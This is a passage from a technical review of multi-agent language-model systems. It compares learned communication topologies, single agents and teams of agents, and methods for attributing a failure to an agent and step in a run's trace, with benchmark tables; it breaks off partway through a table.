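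The learned choices differ by subject in a plausible way. Agents mostly broadcast on mathematics, ask and debate on multiple-choice questions, and often work alone on LiveCodeBench. Much of the 11-point gain over a single prompt on LiveCodeBench therefore probably comes from having several attempts and a final agent to combine them, not from the connections between agents.

### A whole graph in one pass

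Sun, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *TopoDIM*, generate the complete graph before the agents start, with different kinds of links. On an ordinary link, one agent reads another's answer. On a feedback link, an agent criticises another's answer and the other tries again. On a debate link, an agent challenges another for two rounds and then writes its own answer. TopoDIM works as follows:

1. GPT-5 drafts a graph of how the agents' roles relate to each other.
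2. A small network combines that draft with the question to produce a list of numbers describing each agent.
3. A second network goes through the pairs of agents and gives a probability to each kind of link and to no link. The program draws one option per pair and blocks ordinary and debate links that would create a loop.
4. The program keeps only the most probable links and drops any agent left without one.
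5. The agents run in order, and a final agent gives the answer.

TopoDIM learns with the same kind of update as in the three-agent example. Afterwards, each agent gets its own small network that imitates the central one, so the agents can choose their links without a central program. Five agents form ten pairs, and with four options per pair there are about a million possible graphs. Training uses only 40 or 80 questions, so the networks have to generalise from very few examples.

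The reward also includes a bonus for using the three kinds of link evenly. Sun and colleagues tried giving correctness a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, with the rest going to the bonus, which can reach 1.10 before weighting. At a weight of 0.5, a correct answer adds 0.50 to the reward and a perfectly even mix of links adds 0.55. The program can therefore gain more from using its links evenly than from answering correctly when the weight on correctness is 0.3 or 0.5.

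Across six benchmarks, TopoDIM scored higher on average than a single direct prompt, by 3.4 points with Gemma 3 12B, 4.2 with GPT-OSS 120B and 4.0 with DeepSeek-V3.2. It beat debate on a fixed graph by 2.2 to 3.5 points. The abstract's 1.50% gain over the best competing method is relative and equals 1.3 points.

TopoDIM used 1.64 million tokens on MMLU-Pro, 46% fewer than the competing method that used the fewest tokens and 84% fewer than fixed debate. On LiveCodeBench, it used 34% fewer tokens than that competing method.

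### What the search costs

These token counts cover answering questions and leave out the computation used to search for connections, which is easier to see in an earlier method. *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes GTD, a system that starts with random noise in place of a graph and removes the noise in 50 steps, much as image generators do. At each step, GTD draws five candidate graphs, and a small network predicts the accuracy and cost of each. The best candidate guides the next step.

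GTD's predictor was trained by running known topologies on 50 questions. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this took about 400,000 tokens. GTD then used 4.8 million tokens on the full test, and G-Designer, the next-best method, used 15% more. GTD therefore saves about 550 tokens per question, which offsets the initial 400,000 after about 730 questions (ignoring G-Designer's own training). A developer with only a few dozen questions would use more tokens on the initial runs than GTD would save.

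One way to spread the computation a search requires is to reuse its results. In *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collect graphs that another method has optimised for questions in several subjects. They train a network on these graphs to suggest a starting graph for a new question, which an existing method then refines. With Llama 3 8B on MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions, this raised the best method's accuracy from 65.6% to 68.5% and reduced tokens per question by 40%. The reduction does not count the computation used to collect the original graphs, which they did on the full training set.

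A cheaper collection didn't work as well:

| Graphs used for training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (start from scratch) | 65.6 | – |
| Fully optimised | 68.5 | 40 |
| Optimised halfway | 64.3 | 33 |
| Hand-made templates | 62.1 | 18 |
| Random | 60.3 | 21 |

Accuracy is lower with the half-optimised graphs than with no prior, although Zhang and colleagues describe these graphs as a clear improvement. The method seems to move the work of a thorough search to an earlier stage, which is worthwhile only if enough later questions benefit from it. Most of the tests used subjects that the network had seen in training, but Zhang and colleagues also report gains on two new subjects, art and the military.

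### How much of the gain comes from the links

Random graphs are the most useful control, because they keep the extra agents and remove the learning. Sun and colleagues tried them with GPT-OSS 120B:

| Arrangement | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 81.6 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| Fixed debate | 82.9 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Random links | 82.5 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| GPTSwarm | 83.6 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
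| TopoDIM | 87.3 | 80.1 | 80.3 |

Random links did about as well as fixed debate, and TopoDIM beat both by 4 to 5 points, which is fairly good evidence that the choice of links matters. GTD showed a similar pattern on GSM8K with GPT-4o mini, scoring 94.1% with its predictor and 89.7% with random guidance. Some of TopoDIM's advantage comes from GPT-5, though, because replacing GPT-5's draft with a fully connected graph lowered the score by about 1.6 points. TopoDIM's reported scores also match the best result among the five settings compared for the number of links, so Sun and colleagues may have chosen that setting using the test questions, which would inflate the lead.

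The experiments in *Agent Q-Mix* don't compare trained choices with random ones. Three agents with six options each have 216 possible combinations per round, and training covered only 50 runs per subject, so it would be useful to know how well random choices do.

None of the comparisons with a single agent clearly gives both sides the same amount of compute. Agent Q-Mix calls the model up to seven times per question, or ten in mathematics, while the direct prompt uses one call. The closest to a fair control is a vote among five separate attempts, which Jiang and colleagues included in the GTD study. With Qwen-3-8B, one attempt averaged 67.5%, the vote 69.9% and GTD 72.8%, so voting without communication achieved nearly half of GTD's gain over one attempt. The learned graphs usually used fewer tokens than other multi-agent systems, so a larger budget doesn't explain their lead over those systems.

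The single-agent scores are also hard to trust. GPT-OSS 120B alone scored 23% on the 2025 AIME problems in one study and 75% on problems from 2023 to 2025 in the other. The second score is higher than the 63% the same model reached with Agent Q-Mix. Different problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 52 points. The model may have had far fewer tokens to reason with in the first study, where Agent Q-Mix used 708,000 tokens on the 100 Beyond-AIME problems, or about 700 per call, which is very little for hard mathematics. If the model was restricted in this way, part of Agent Q-Mix's large gain comes from letting it make several attempts.

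The benchmarks in all four studies consist of short programming tasks or questions with one answer. None requires a long series of tool calls that change a shared environment, as the office tasks in Workbench and the crafting tasks in PlanCraft do. The verify option in Agent Q-Mix only sends the output to another agent, so it isn't evidence about tool use either. It remains unclear whether a learned graph would avoid the losses that Kim and colleagues found on PlanCraft.

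Switching to a much stronger model raises scores far more than using a learned graph does. Gemma 3 12B rose from 58.9% to 62.2% with TopoDIM, but the newer and larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 86.1% with one prompt. Llama 3 8B with the learned prior reached 68.5% on MMLU, while DeepSeek-V3 scored about 84% alone. When models are similar in strength, the graph can change which one scores higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 alone scored 1.6 points below GPT-OSS 120B. With TopoDIM, it scored over two points above GPT-OSS alone, but at a higher cost per question than one prompt.

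### Reconstructing a run when the graph changes

Suppose the deployment pipeline used a learned graph, and the engineer's manifest left out the verified image. With fixed links, an investigator would know that the engineer had received the manager's message and lost the requirement. With a learned graph, the program that drew it may have removed that link or dropped the manager from the run, so the requirement may never have reached the engineer. The manifest would look the same in either case, so the investigator couldn't find the cause from the manifest alone.

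Rerunning a failed task may not reproduce the graph that the failed run used. TopoDIM draws its links at random. A trained Agent Q-Mix always takes the highest-valued options, but the values depend on earlier messages and token counts, which change when the language model words an answer differently. The investigator therefore needs a record of the graph from every round of the failed run. That record can show that a link was missing but not why, because the network that chose the links outputs only numbers.

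Changing the graph between runs also makes failures harder to compare. If a thousand runs share one graph, a developer can see which agent fails most often, but with a million possible graphs, few failed runs may share a graph. A developer can avoid this by searching once, as GPTSwarm does, and using the resulting graph for every run. In the tests with GPT-OSS 120B, GPTSwarm averaged 2.5 points less than TopoDIM, which is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by keeping the graph fixed.

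## Whether better models make structure matter less

In the experiments with learned graphs, switching to a much stronger model raised scores far more than rearranging the agents did. A sceptic could conclude that arrangement will stop mattering as models improve. That might mean either that one good agent will make the team unnecessary, or that teams will remain useful but good models will do about equally well however a developer connects them. Some studies support one of these claims and contradict the other.

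### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while it reasons, not counting the prompt or the final answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions from the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue that require combining several facts.

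The single agent spent the whole budget in one call. The teams divided it:

- *Sequential*: a planner breaks the question into steps, workers take one step each in order, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- *Parallel subtasks*: workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- *Parallel roles*: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all read the full question.
- *Debate*: two agents answer and then criticise each other.
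- *Ensemble*: several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

| Arrangement | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
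| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, no arrangement produces much useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the highest average at every budget. Its lead over the best team peaks at 3 points with 1,000 tokens and shrinks to 0.3 points with 10,000. At that largest budget, three of the five teams do about as well as the single agent.

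The budgets were upper limits that the systems didn't always reach. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 250 thinking tokens per question as a single agent and 500 as a sequential team. The team scored lower on MuSiQue even though it used about twice as many thinking tokens, which strengthens the evidence against it.

*PACE* reports that teams in this study scored on average only 0.7 points below the single agent, but that average includes the 100-token budget, where most of the teams were well ahead. At the other budgets, the sequential team trailed the single agent by an average of 3.3 points and debate trailed it by 1.4.

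The Stanford study's result fits Anthropic's 2025 finding that token use explained most of the variance in performance on BrowseComp. But the agents in the study had no tools, so it doesn't cover the parallel web searches Anthropic built its system to run.

The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that teams helped weaker models more. Tran and Kiela, who attribute that finding to Kim and colleagues, got scores that suggest the opposite. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10,000 tokens, the best team beat the single agent by about 3 points on both benchmarks. On MuSiQue, the best team lost to the single agent by 2 points with Qwen3 and by 6 with DeepSeek. Picking the best of five teams favours the teams, and the Gemini teams may have used more tokens. The scores are therefore only weak evidence that stronger models benefit more, and they don't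 support the claim that weaker models do.

### Why a handoff can only lose information

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has read and worked out, and M a message that another agent writes on the basis of C. The message can't contain anything about Y that isn't already in C. In the notation of information theory,

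I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I(Y; C) is how much knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. This is the data processing inequality.

The lowest error rate possible with C is never higher than the lowest possible with the message M. An agent that has C could write M to itself and apply any method that gets an answer from M, so it would be right exactly as often as an agent that has only M. It may also have a better method that uses the rest of C.

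In the deployment pipeline, for example, a single agent with both the manager's and the auditor's instructions could write the two messages and then do whatever the engineer did. If it uses its information as well as possible, it can't do worse than the engineer.

Real models don't use information as well as possible. A model may do better on a second attempt, or with a shorter text, even though neither gives it new information. *PACE* makes a similar point about debates in which every agent has the same evidence. Such a debate can't add information, but it is one way to use more computation, so we can't tell from theory alone whether it beats a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

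The inequality also assumes that one agent could have all of C. If the documents don't fit into a single context window, or if agents fetch different pages during the run, no single agent has everything the team has read.

### When one agent uses its context badly

To test this exception, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3-30B read before answering MuSiQue questions. They deleted 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens, or replaced the same share with a mask symbol or with random tokens. In a fourth test, they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

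The single agent did better than the sequential team when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced. The two were close at 50%, and the team was better at 70%. When tokens were deleted, the single agent kept a small lead even at 70%. When irrelevant sentences were added, it stayed ahead throughout.

Both systems seem to have read the same damaged text, so the inequality still applies, with the damaged text in place of C. The team had no better information than the single agent, so it must have used that information better. Working in steps may have kept one misleading word from affecting all of the reasoning.

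Developers will rarely see a document in which 70% of the words are random. Irrelevant sentences are more realistic, and they didn't reverse the result. The argument that teams help with very long contexts therefore rests mostly on earlier research, which found that models overlook information in the middle of long texts.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) responds to the Stanford argument with a condition for when splitting a task helps. According to the paper, the single agent is guaranteed to win only if its accuracy per step doesn't depend on how much text is in its context. If accuracy falls as the context fills, a fresh agent is more accurate at each step, but the handoff causes some loss. When every agent does just one step, splitting wins beyond some task length only if the eventual rise in errors from a fuller context is greater than the loss from one handoff.

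Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fresh agent makes an error on 1% of steps, an agent with a full context makes one on 4%, and a handoff loses something important 2% of the time. Splitting a long enough task among one-step agents would then reduce failures, because the 3 points of error it avoids exceed the 2% handoff risk. If handoffs lost something important 5% of the time, one-step agents would never do better than a single agent. Agents that each did ten steps still might, because each would face the 5% risk once and avoid up to 3 points of error on every step. MAKER's million moves are an extreme case in which a handoff almost never loses anything important.

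In the Stanford error analysis of 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question, which helped when the single agent had never thought of the right answer. But in 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning and was missing from its final output.

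### Strong models in complicated teams

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six methods that automatically design a team of agents. Using GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they compared each team with a majority vote among five separate attempts by the same model. The vote usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. A majority vote among GPT-5 attempts also outscored the best GPT-4o teams while using less than half as many tokens.

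The same experiments give a reason to doubt that structure matters less for strong models. Teams produced large gains only on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a complex design. The result is compatible with the saturation threshold of Kim and colleagues, because these questions are hard enough that even a strong model has room to improve.

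They then built a task that should suit a team. An agent gets a month of share prices for many companies and a list of investors' trades, and must work out which investor could first (or last) have reached a given profit. The calculations for different investors don't depend on each other. The vote still beat the automatically designed teams. But their hand-designed system, with separate agents to extract prices and do the arithmetic, balanced accuracy and cost better than the vote did for every model they compared on this task except GPT-4o. Ordinary Python code assigned the system's subtasks and made the final comparison, so part of the gain may come from the code.

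*PACE* found 123 cases across nine published studies in which a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported a vote or similar sampled baseline. In 53 of them, the team did no better than that baseline. Against baselines with several samples or a matched budget, teams trailed by an average of 2.8 points with reasoning models and 5.3 with ordinary instruction-following models. These averages are weak evidence about teams in general because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits. The two kinds of model were also tested on different mixes of tasks.

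### Arrangements that converge

The clearest evidence that structure matters less with better models comes from Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*. They ran five models in five arrangements on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, calls to software functions, programming, and questions that combine several documents:

- *Independent*: three agents answer separately, and a fixed rule combines the answers.
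- *Summariser*: three specialists work in parallel, and a fourth agent merges their work.
- *Chain*: agents take turns solving the problem and criticising the solution.
- *Peer exchange*: three agents answer, read each other's answers, answer again and vote.
- *Selected roles*: a small model reads the work so far and picks which of five roles goes next.

The table shows the average score over the five benchmarks.

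| Model | Independent | Summariser | Chain | Peer exchange | Selected roles | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.4 | 58.8 | 53.1 | 49.1 | 65.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.4 | 62.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 | 67.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64.1 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.6 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.7 |

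The gap between the best and worst arrangement shrinks with each better model. It also falls by three-quarters in log odds, from 0.68 to 0.17, so scores approaching a ceiling don't explain the change. The selected-roles arrangement has an unfair advantage with the smallest model, because the selector is always the larger Qwen3.5-9B. Without that arrangement, the gap still falls from 9.7 points to 1.8. In AgentCollabBench, topology also mattered most for the weakest model.

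Even with better models, arrangement can affect a single task more than the average across tasks suggests. On the science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69% with peer exchange and 80% with selected roles, so a developer working on one task could still gain a lot from the right arrangement.

These data also come close to supporting the strong version of the claim about structure, that a weaker model in a good arrangement beats a stronger model at the same cost. Cai and colleagues measured cost in tokens weighted by each model's price. Qwen3.5-27B with selected roles averaged 69.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone averaged 66.7% at the same cost. More than half of this lead came from the questions about several documents, where the single agent's score depended heavily on its prompt. An optimised prompt raised the single agent's average to 68.3%, which cut the lead to 0.9 points. The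 cost of the multi-agent system also excludes the model that selects the roles. The result is encouraging for the strong version, but the margin is small and the two models are close in ability.

### Which roles need the strongest model

Cai and colleagues mainly wanted to find out where in a team a developer can use cheaper models. Their system, UniMASO, starts with Qwen3.5-9B in every role. It tries new prompts and models for one agent at a time, and scores each change by the agent's output, its effect on later agents, the final answer and the cost. It then adjusts the choices so that they work together.

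For roles that summarise or process structured information, the search picked Qwen3.5-9B most often, 43.5% of the time. For reasoning and verification, it picked the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash most often, 45.5% of the time. Similarly, the mixed hubs that Kim and colleagues tested did slightly better with the strong model among the workers than as the orchestrator. The percentages measure only how often the search picked each model, not how much the score would drop with a weaker model in a given role.

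In the summariser arrangement, the mixed team scored 70.4% using 30.9 million weighted tokens per benchmark. The best team made up entirely of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored a negligible 0.6 points lower but used 208.3 million. The search used about a third more tokens than running the finished teams once on all five benchmarks, so the tokens saved soon exceed those spent on the search if the alternative is a team of the most expensive model.

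Prompts and models have to fit each other. When UniMASO chose the prompts first and the models afterwards, the average score fell to 66.4% and the cost doubled.

### Seven governments and three models

If the best arrangement depends on the model, a developer can't carry over a good design when a new model comes out. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) tested this in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, using seven arrangements based on historical governments. In the Tang China arrangement, a planner makes a proposal, a gatekeeper can send it back for revision, and six ministries then carry it out in parallel. The Mongol arrangement is a chain of six agents. The Edo Japan arrangement hands work to four domains that act independently.

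The table shows scores as percentages on PinchBench, a set of 23 office-style tasks with tools, for these three and a single agent.

| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31 | 22 | 64 |
| Tang (gatekeeper) | 88 | 22 | 27 |
| Mongol (chain) | 59 | 67 | 46 |
| Edo (parallel domains) | 84 | 12 | 88 |

Each model did best in a different arrangement, and the best one for MiniMax was the worst of the eight for Gemini. A gatekeeper can help some models, but it failed with Kimi because it kept rejecting proposals, up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without an approval.

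The size of these differences is doubtful, partly because each combination ran only once, on few tasks. Kimi had the lowest average on PinchBench but the highest on ClaweBench, a set of 104 longer tasks. The gap between the best and worst arrangement on ClaweBench was only 8 to 12 points. As a single agent on PinchBench, Kimi used about 4,000 tokens per task and scored zero on 18 tasks, while Gemini used 241,000 tokens per task. Some agents may have made few attempts to use the tools. If so, part of the nearly 60-point gap measures whether a set of prompts got the model to act at all.

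Each form of government that Fei and colleagues tested has its own number of agents and its own prompts, which give every agent a historical persona, although they describe the form of government as the only thing that varied. Their results are better evidence for retesting an arrangement when the model changes than for using any particular arrangement.

### Changing the agents and keeping the structure

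A developer can also change the agents without changing the connections between them. Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026) separated these two choices in *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*. Their systems label short texts in nine languages with up to six emotions, always using three model calls. The calls either run in parallel, with their answers combined by vote, or run in a chain, where each call revises the previous answer. The calls differ through either random sampling, different prompts, or separate training on labelled examples.

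The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

| How the calls differ | Qwen2.5-14B, parallel | Qwen2.5-14B, chain | Llama 3.1 8B, parallel | Llama 3.1 8B, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 40.7 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 47.0 |
| Different prompts | 40.7 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| Separate training | 52.8 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

Switching between parallel calls and a chain changed the score by 0.2 to 4.4 points. In the parallel arrangement, separate training scored 8 to 12 points higher than the other two methods. Shernazarov and colleagues point out that training also makes each agent better at the task, so this gain doesn't show that differences between agents help.

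Even the largest effect of topology may come from how the parallel answers were combined. With Qwen and different prompts, the chain beat the parallel calls by 4.4 points when the parallel calls used a majority vote. The vote had been discarding useful answers, and when the system used the most confident call's answer instead, the parallel score rose from 40.7 to 45.1 and the difference disappeared.

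Training the agents also reversed the ranking of the topologies with Qwen. A chain helps when the first answer is weak and later agents can add to it, but when the first agent is good, later agents have more correct answers to overwrite.

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to exchange information, the skill that failed in the split mazes. The agents have to choose the option with the highest total in a table of ratings, but each sees only part of the table. Because a program has the whole table and a record of what each agent has seen, it can calculate how much a message helps.

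It does this with a quantity called team surprisal:

team surprisal = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

The sum runs over all the agents. Suppose one agent reports that option A is safe, and this raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates. Each teammate's surprisal falls by one bit, so the message is worth two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone already knows earns no reward. Neither does a lucky guess, because the agent must have evidence for what it reports. The program scores a question by how much a truthful answer would help, and it separately rewards agents for correctly using the ratings they receive.

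After this training, three small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B) improved on all seven collaboration tasks they had not trained on, including the benchmark with the split mazes. The agents shared more of their private evidence and ignored teammates less often. Some of the loss that seems to come from dividing a task therefore comes from the models' lack of skill, which training can reduce without changing the topology. Better communication could also make teams more useful, which is the opposite of what the sceptic expects.

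### Effect sizes within the same experiment

The table compares the effects of changing the structure and changing the model within each experiment. "Change of structure" is the difference in points between the best and worst arrangement with the model fixed. "Change of model" is the difference in points between the best and worst model with the arrangement fixed. Each range covers these differences across all the models or arrangements in that experiment, and is calculated from the experiment's published scores.

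| Experiment | Models | Arrangements | Change of structure | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela, FRAMES, 10,000 tokens | 4 | 6 | 3–6 | 41–46 |
| Tran and Kiela, MuSiQue, 10,000 tokens | 4 | 6 | 4–10 | 16–21 |
| Fei and colleagues, PinchBench | 3 | 8 | 57–61 | 21–75 |
| Fei and colleagues, ClaweBench | 3 | 8 | 8–12 | 27–36 |
| Cai and colleagues, average of five benchmarks | 5 | 5 | 4–16 | 5–18 |
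| Shernazarov and colleagues, emotion detection | 2 | 2 | 0.2–4.4 | 0.1–4.4 |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because the studies cover different ranges of models and arrangements. The model clearly has a larger effect than the arrangement in the FRAMES, MuSiQue and ClaweBench rows. The ranges for the two effects overlap in the other three rows, although the PinchBench figures are the least trustworthy in the table.

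The Stanford scores also don't show the convergence that Cai and colleagues found. On FRAMES, Qwen3-30B scored between 24% and 27% across arrangements, a range of 3 points, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by 6 points. A likely reason for Qwen3's smaller range is that it lacked many of the necessary facts, which connecting copies of the same model can't supply.

The newest models in these experiments are Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4, both from 2026. The Stanford study used Gemini 2.5 and older open models, and the emotion study used models from 2024. None of the six comparisons includes a frontier model released in autumn 2026. The 3.7-point gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best available evidence of how much arrangement matters with a strong model, but it comes mostly from short questions. Agents on long tasks with tools have many more chances to lose information or repeat an error.

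## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

To fix a multi-agent system after a failed run, a developer has to know which agent went wrong and when. The trace may contain the answer, but the agent that made the visible mistake is often not the one that caused it. Researchers call the search for the cause "failure attribution". In most recent work, they try to automate it with language models because reading long traces by hand is slow.

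### What counts as the decisive error

Given the trace of a failed run, the task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let τ[t] be the run that results if someone replaces step t with a correct one and lets the agents continue from there. Then

decisive step = the smallest t for which τ[t] succeeds

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

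In this invented example, a user asks how much a company's revenue grew from 2023 to 2024:

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for the revenue in both years |
| 2 | Researcher | Reports $40 million for 2023 and $55 million for 2024 |
| 3 | Analyst | Sets up the formula (55 − 40)/40 |
| 4 | Coder | Calculates 0.375 |
| 5 | Writer | Answers that revenue grew by 37.5% |

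The company's revenue in 2023 was really $50 million, so revenue grew by 10%. The researcher took the $40 million from a report that covered only nine months. The wrong answer appears at step 5, three steps after its cause. The analyst and the coder handled the figures correctly, and their arithmetic would pass a check. If the researcher had given the right figure at step 2, the later agents would have arrived at 10%, so step 2 is decisive and the researcher is responsible.

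### Where the definition breaks down

Even in this short trace, step 1 could also be the decisive step. The orchestrator didn't specify that it needed full-year figures, and a clearer request might have led the researcher to the right report. But careful readers could disagree about whether a vague request counts as a mistake. Rerunning the task with a clearer request may not settle whether step 1 was decisive, because language models' outputs vary from run to run. The correction might lead to success in seven runs out of ten, and the definition doesn't include a minimum success rate.

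Some runs contain two errors that are each enough to cause failure. Suppose the writer also named the wrong company. Correcting only step 2 would leave the wrong company in the answer, unless the writer happened to avoid its mistake when the run continued from there. Correcting only the company's name would leave the wrong percentage. Runs with several errors are common. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that 81% of the 143 traces in TRAIL, a collection of annotated agent runs, contain more than one marked error, and that the average is four.

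Omissions are even harder to trace to a step. In the deployment pipeline, the engineer left out the verified image at the step where it wrote the manifest. But it also never asked which image was right, and that omission doesn't belong to any particular step.

Naagarajan and Streif measured how often a failure has a clear location, using single agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed 596 failed runs and looked for the first action after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11%) contained such an action. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal, and the researchers labelled the stopping point by convention.

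This test identifies the step after which failure could no longer be avoided, which is not the same as the earliest mistake worth correcting. In the revenue example, step 2 is decisive under the usual definition, even though any agent could still have checked the report before the writer answered. So the 11% doesn't mean that only 11% of failures have a traceable cause. The share also varies a lot. With the same model, it was 2% for retail tasks and 36% for airline tasks, and with GPT-4.1 on a newer set of telecom tasks, it was 87%.

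### The Who&When benchmark

Most research on this task uses Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Annotators marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each failed run. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed those in the other 58. The benchmark's baseline methods give the trace to an ordinary language model, all at once or one step at a time.

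The original step accuracies were low, at 25.5% on the algorithm-generated runs and 8.8% on the hand-crafted ones. Naagarajan and Streif compared them with rules that don't read the trace. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the algorithm-generated runs. Always naming the last step is right in about 12% of the hand-crafted runs, which is more often than the original methods were.

Later methods do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) reran the two baselines with Claude Opus 5 and compared them with newer systems. The table shows the percentage of runs for which each method named the right agent or step without seeing the correct final answer.

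| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| One step at a time | Claude Opus 5 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
| A2P | GPT-4o | 65.4 | 47.5 | 58.6 | 29.3 |
| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 51.6 | – | 22.4 |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
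| Adaptive Influence Graph | Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

The method in the last row has one agent turn the trace into a graph. Each node covers one or more steps and summarizes what the agent received and produced. An arrow connects an earlier node to a later one if the later node reused something that contributed to the failure from the earlier node. A second agent then follows the arrows backwards from a suspicious node, and moves the blame to an earlier node only if the original trace supports it. In the revenue example, the second agent could start from the writer's 37.5% and follow the number back through the coder and the analyst to the researcher.

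On the algorithm-generated runs, it led RAFFLES only slightly, finding the right step in 69 of 125 runs compared with 65 of 126. On the hand-crafted runs, three methods tied at 17 of 58 (29.3%). The older method FAMAS scored 41.4% there, but it had access to the correct final answer.

The way a trace is presented can greatly affect step accuracy. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, raised Sonnet 4's step accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 19.8% to 45.2%, but Opus 5's by only 2.4 points. In a separate comparison, 76% of Sonnet 4's wrong answers on the raw trace named the right agent but the wrong step. With the full method, all four models that Bakish and colleagues tested scored between 53% and 55%.

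*AgenTracer* trained a small model to find the agent and step that caused a failure, using runs with deliberately inserted faults. The model's step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs was 37.3%, well above Sonnet 4 with the raw trace but below Sonnet 4 with grouped steps.

Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their method's answers on these runs fall within three steps of the annotated one. This is less impressive than it sounds, because that range can include seven steps, which is much of a typical run. The runs averaged only 7.5 groups when they grouped consecutive steps by agent.

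### Testing for a type of failure before naming an agent

A model that looks for the guilty agent first may judge each agent by its own messages and miss errors that only appear when several messages are compared. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, reverse the order:

1. The system turns each of 14 failure types into a statement, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements in the trajectory."
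2. A language model reads the whole trace and decides whether it supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.
3. For each supported statement, the model names the agent or agents responsible.

Letting the model leave a statement undecided matters because many traces contain weak hints of a failure, and a yes-or-no question would force it to guess. VerifyMAS doesn't identify the step that caused the failure.

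The table shows percentage F1 scores on Who&When for four models before and after adding VerifyMAS. Under "Both", an answer is correct only if it pairs the right agent with the right type of failure.

| Model | Type of failure | Agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
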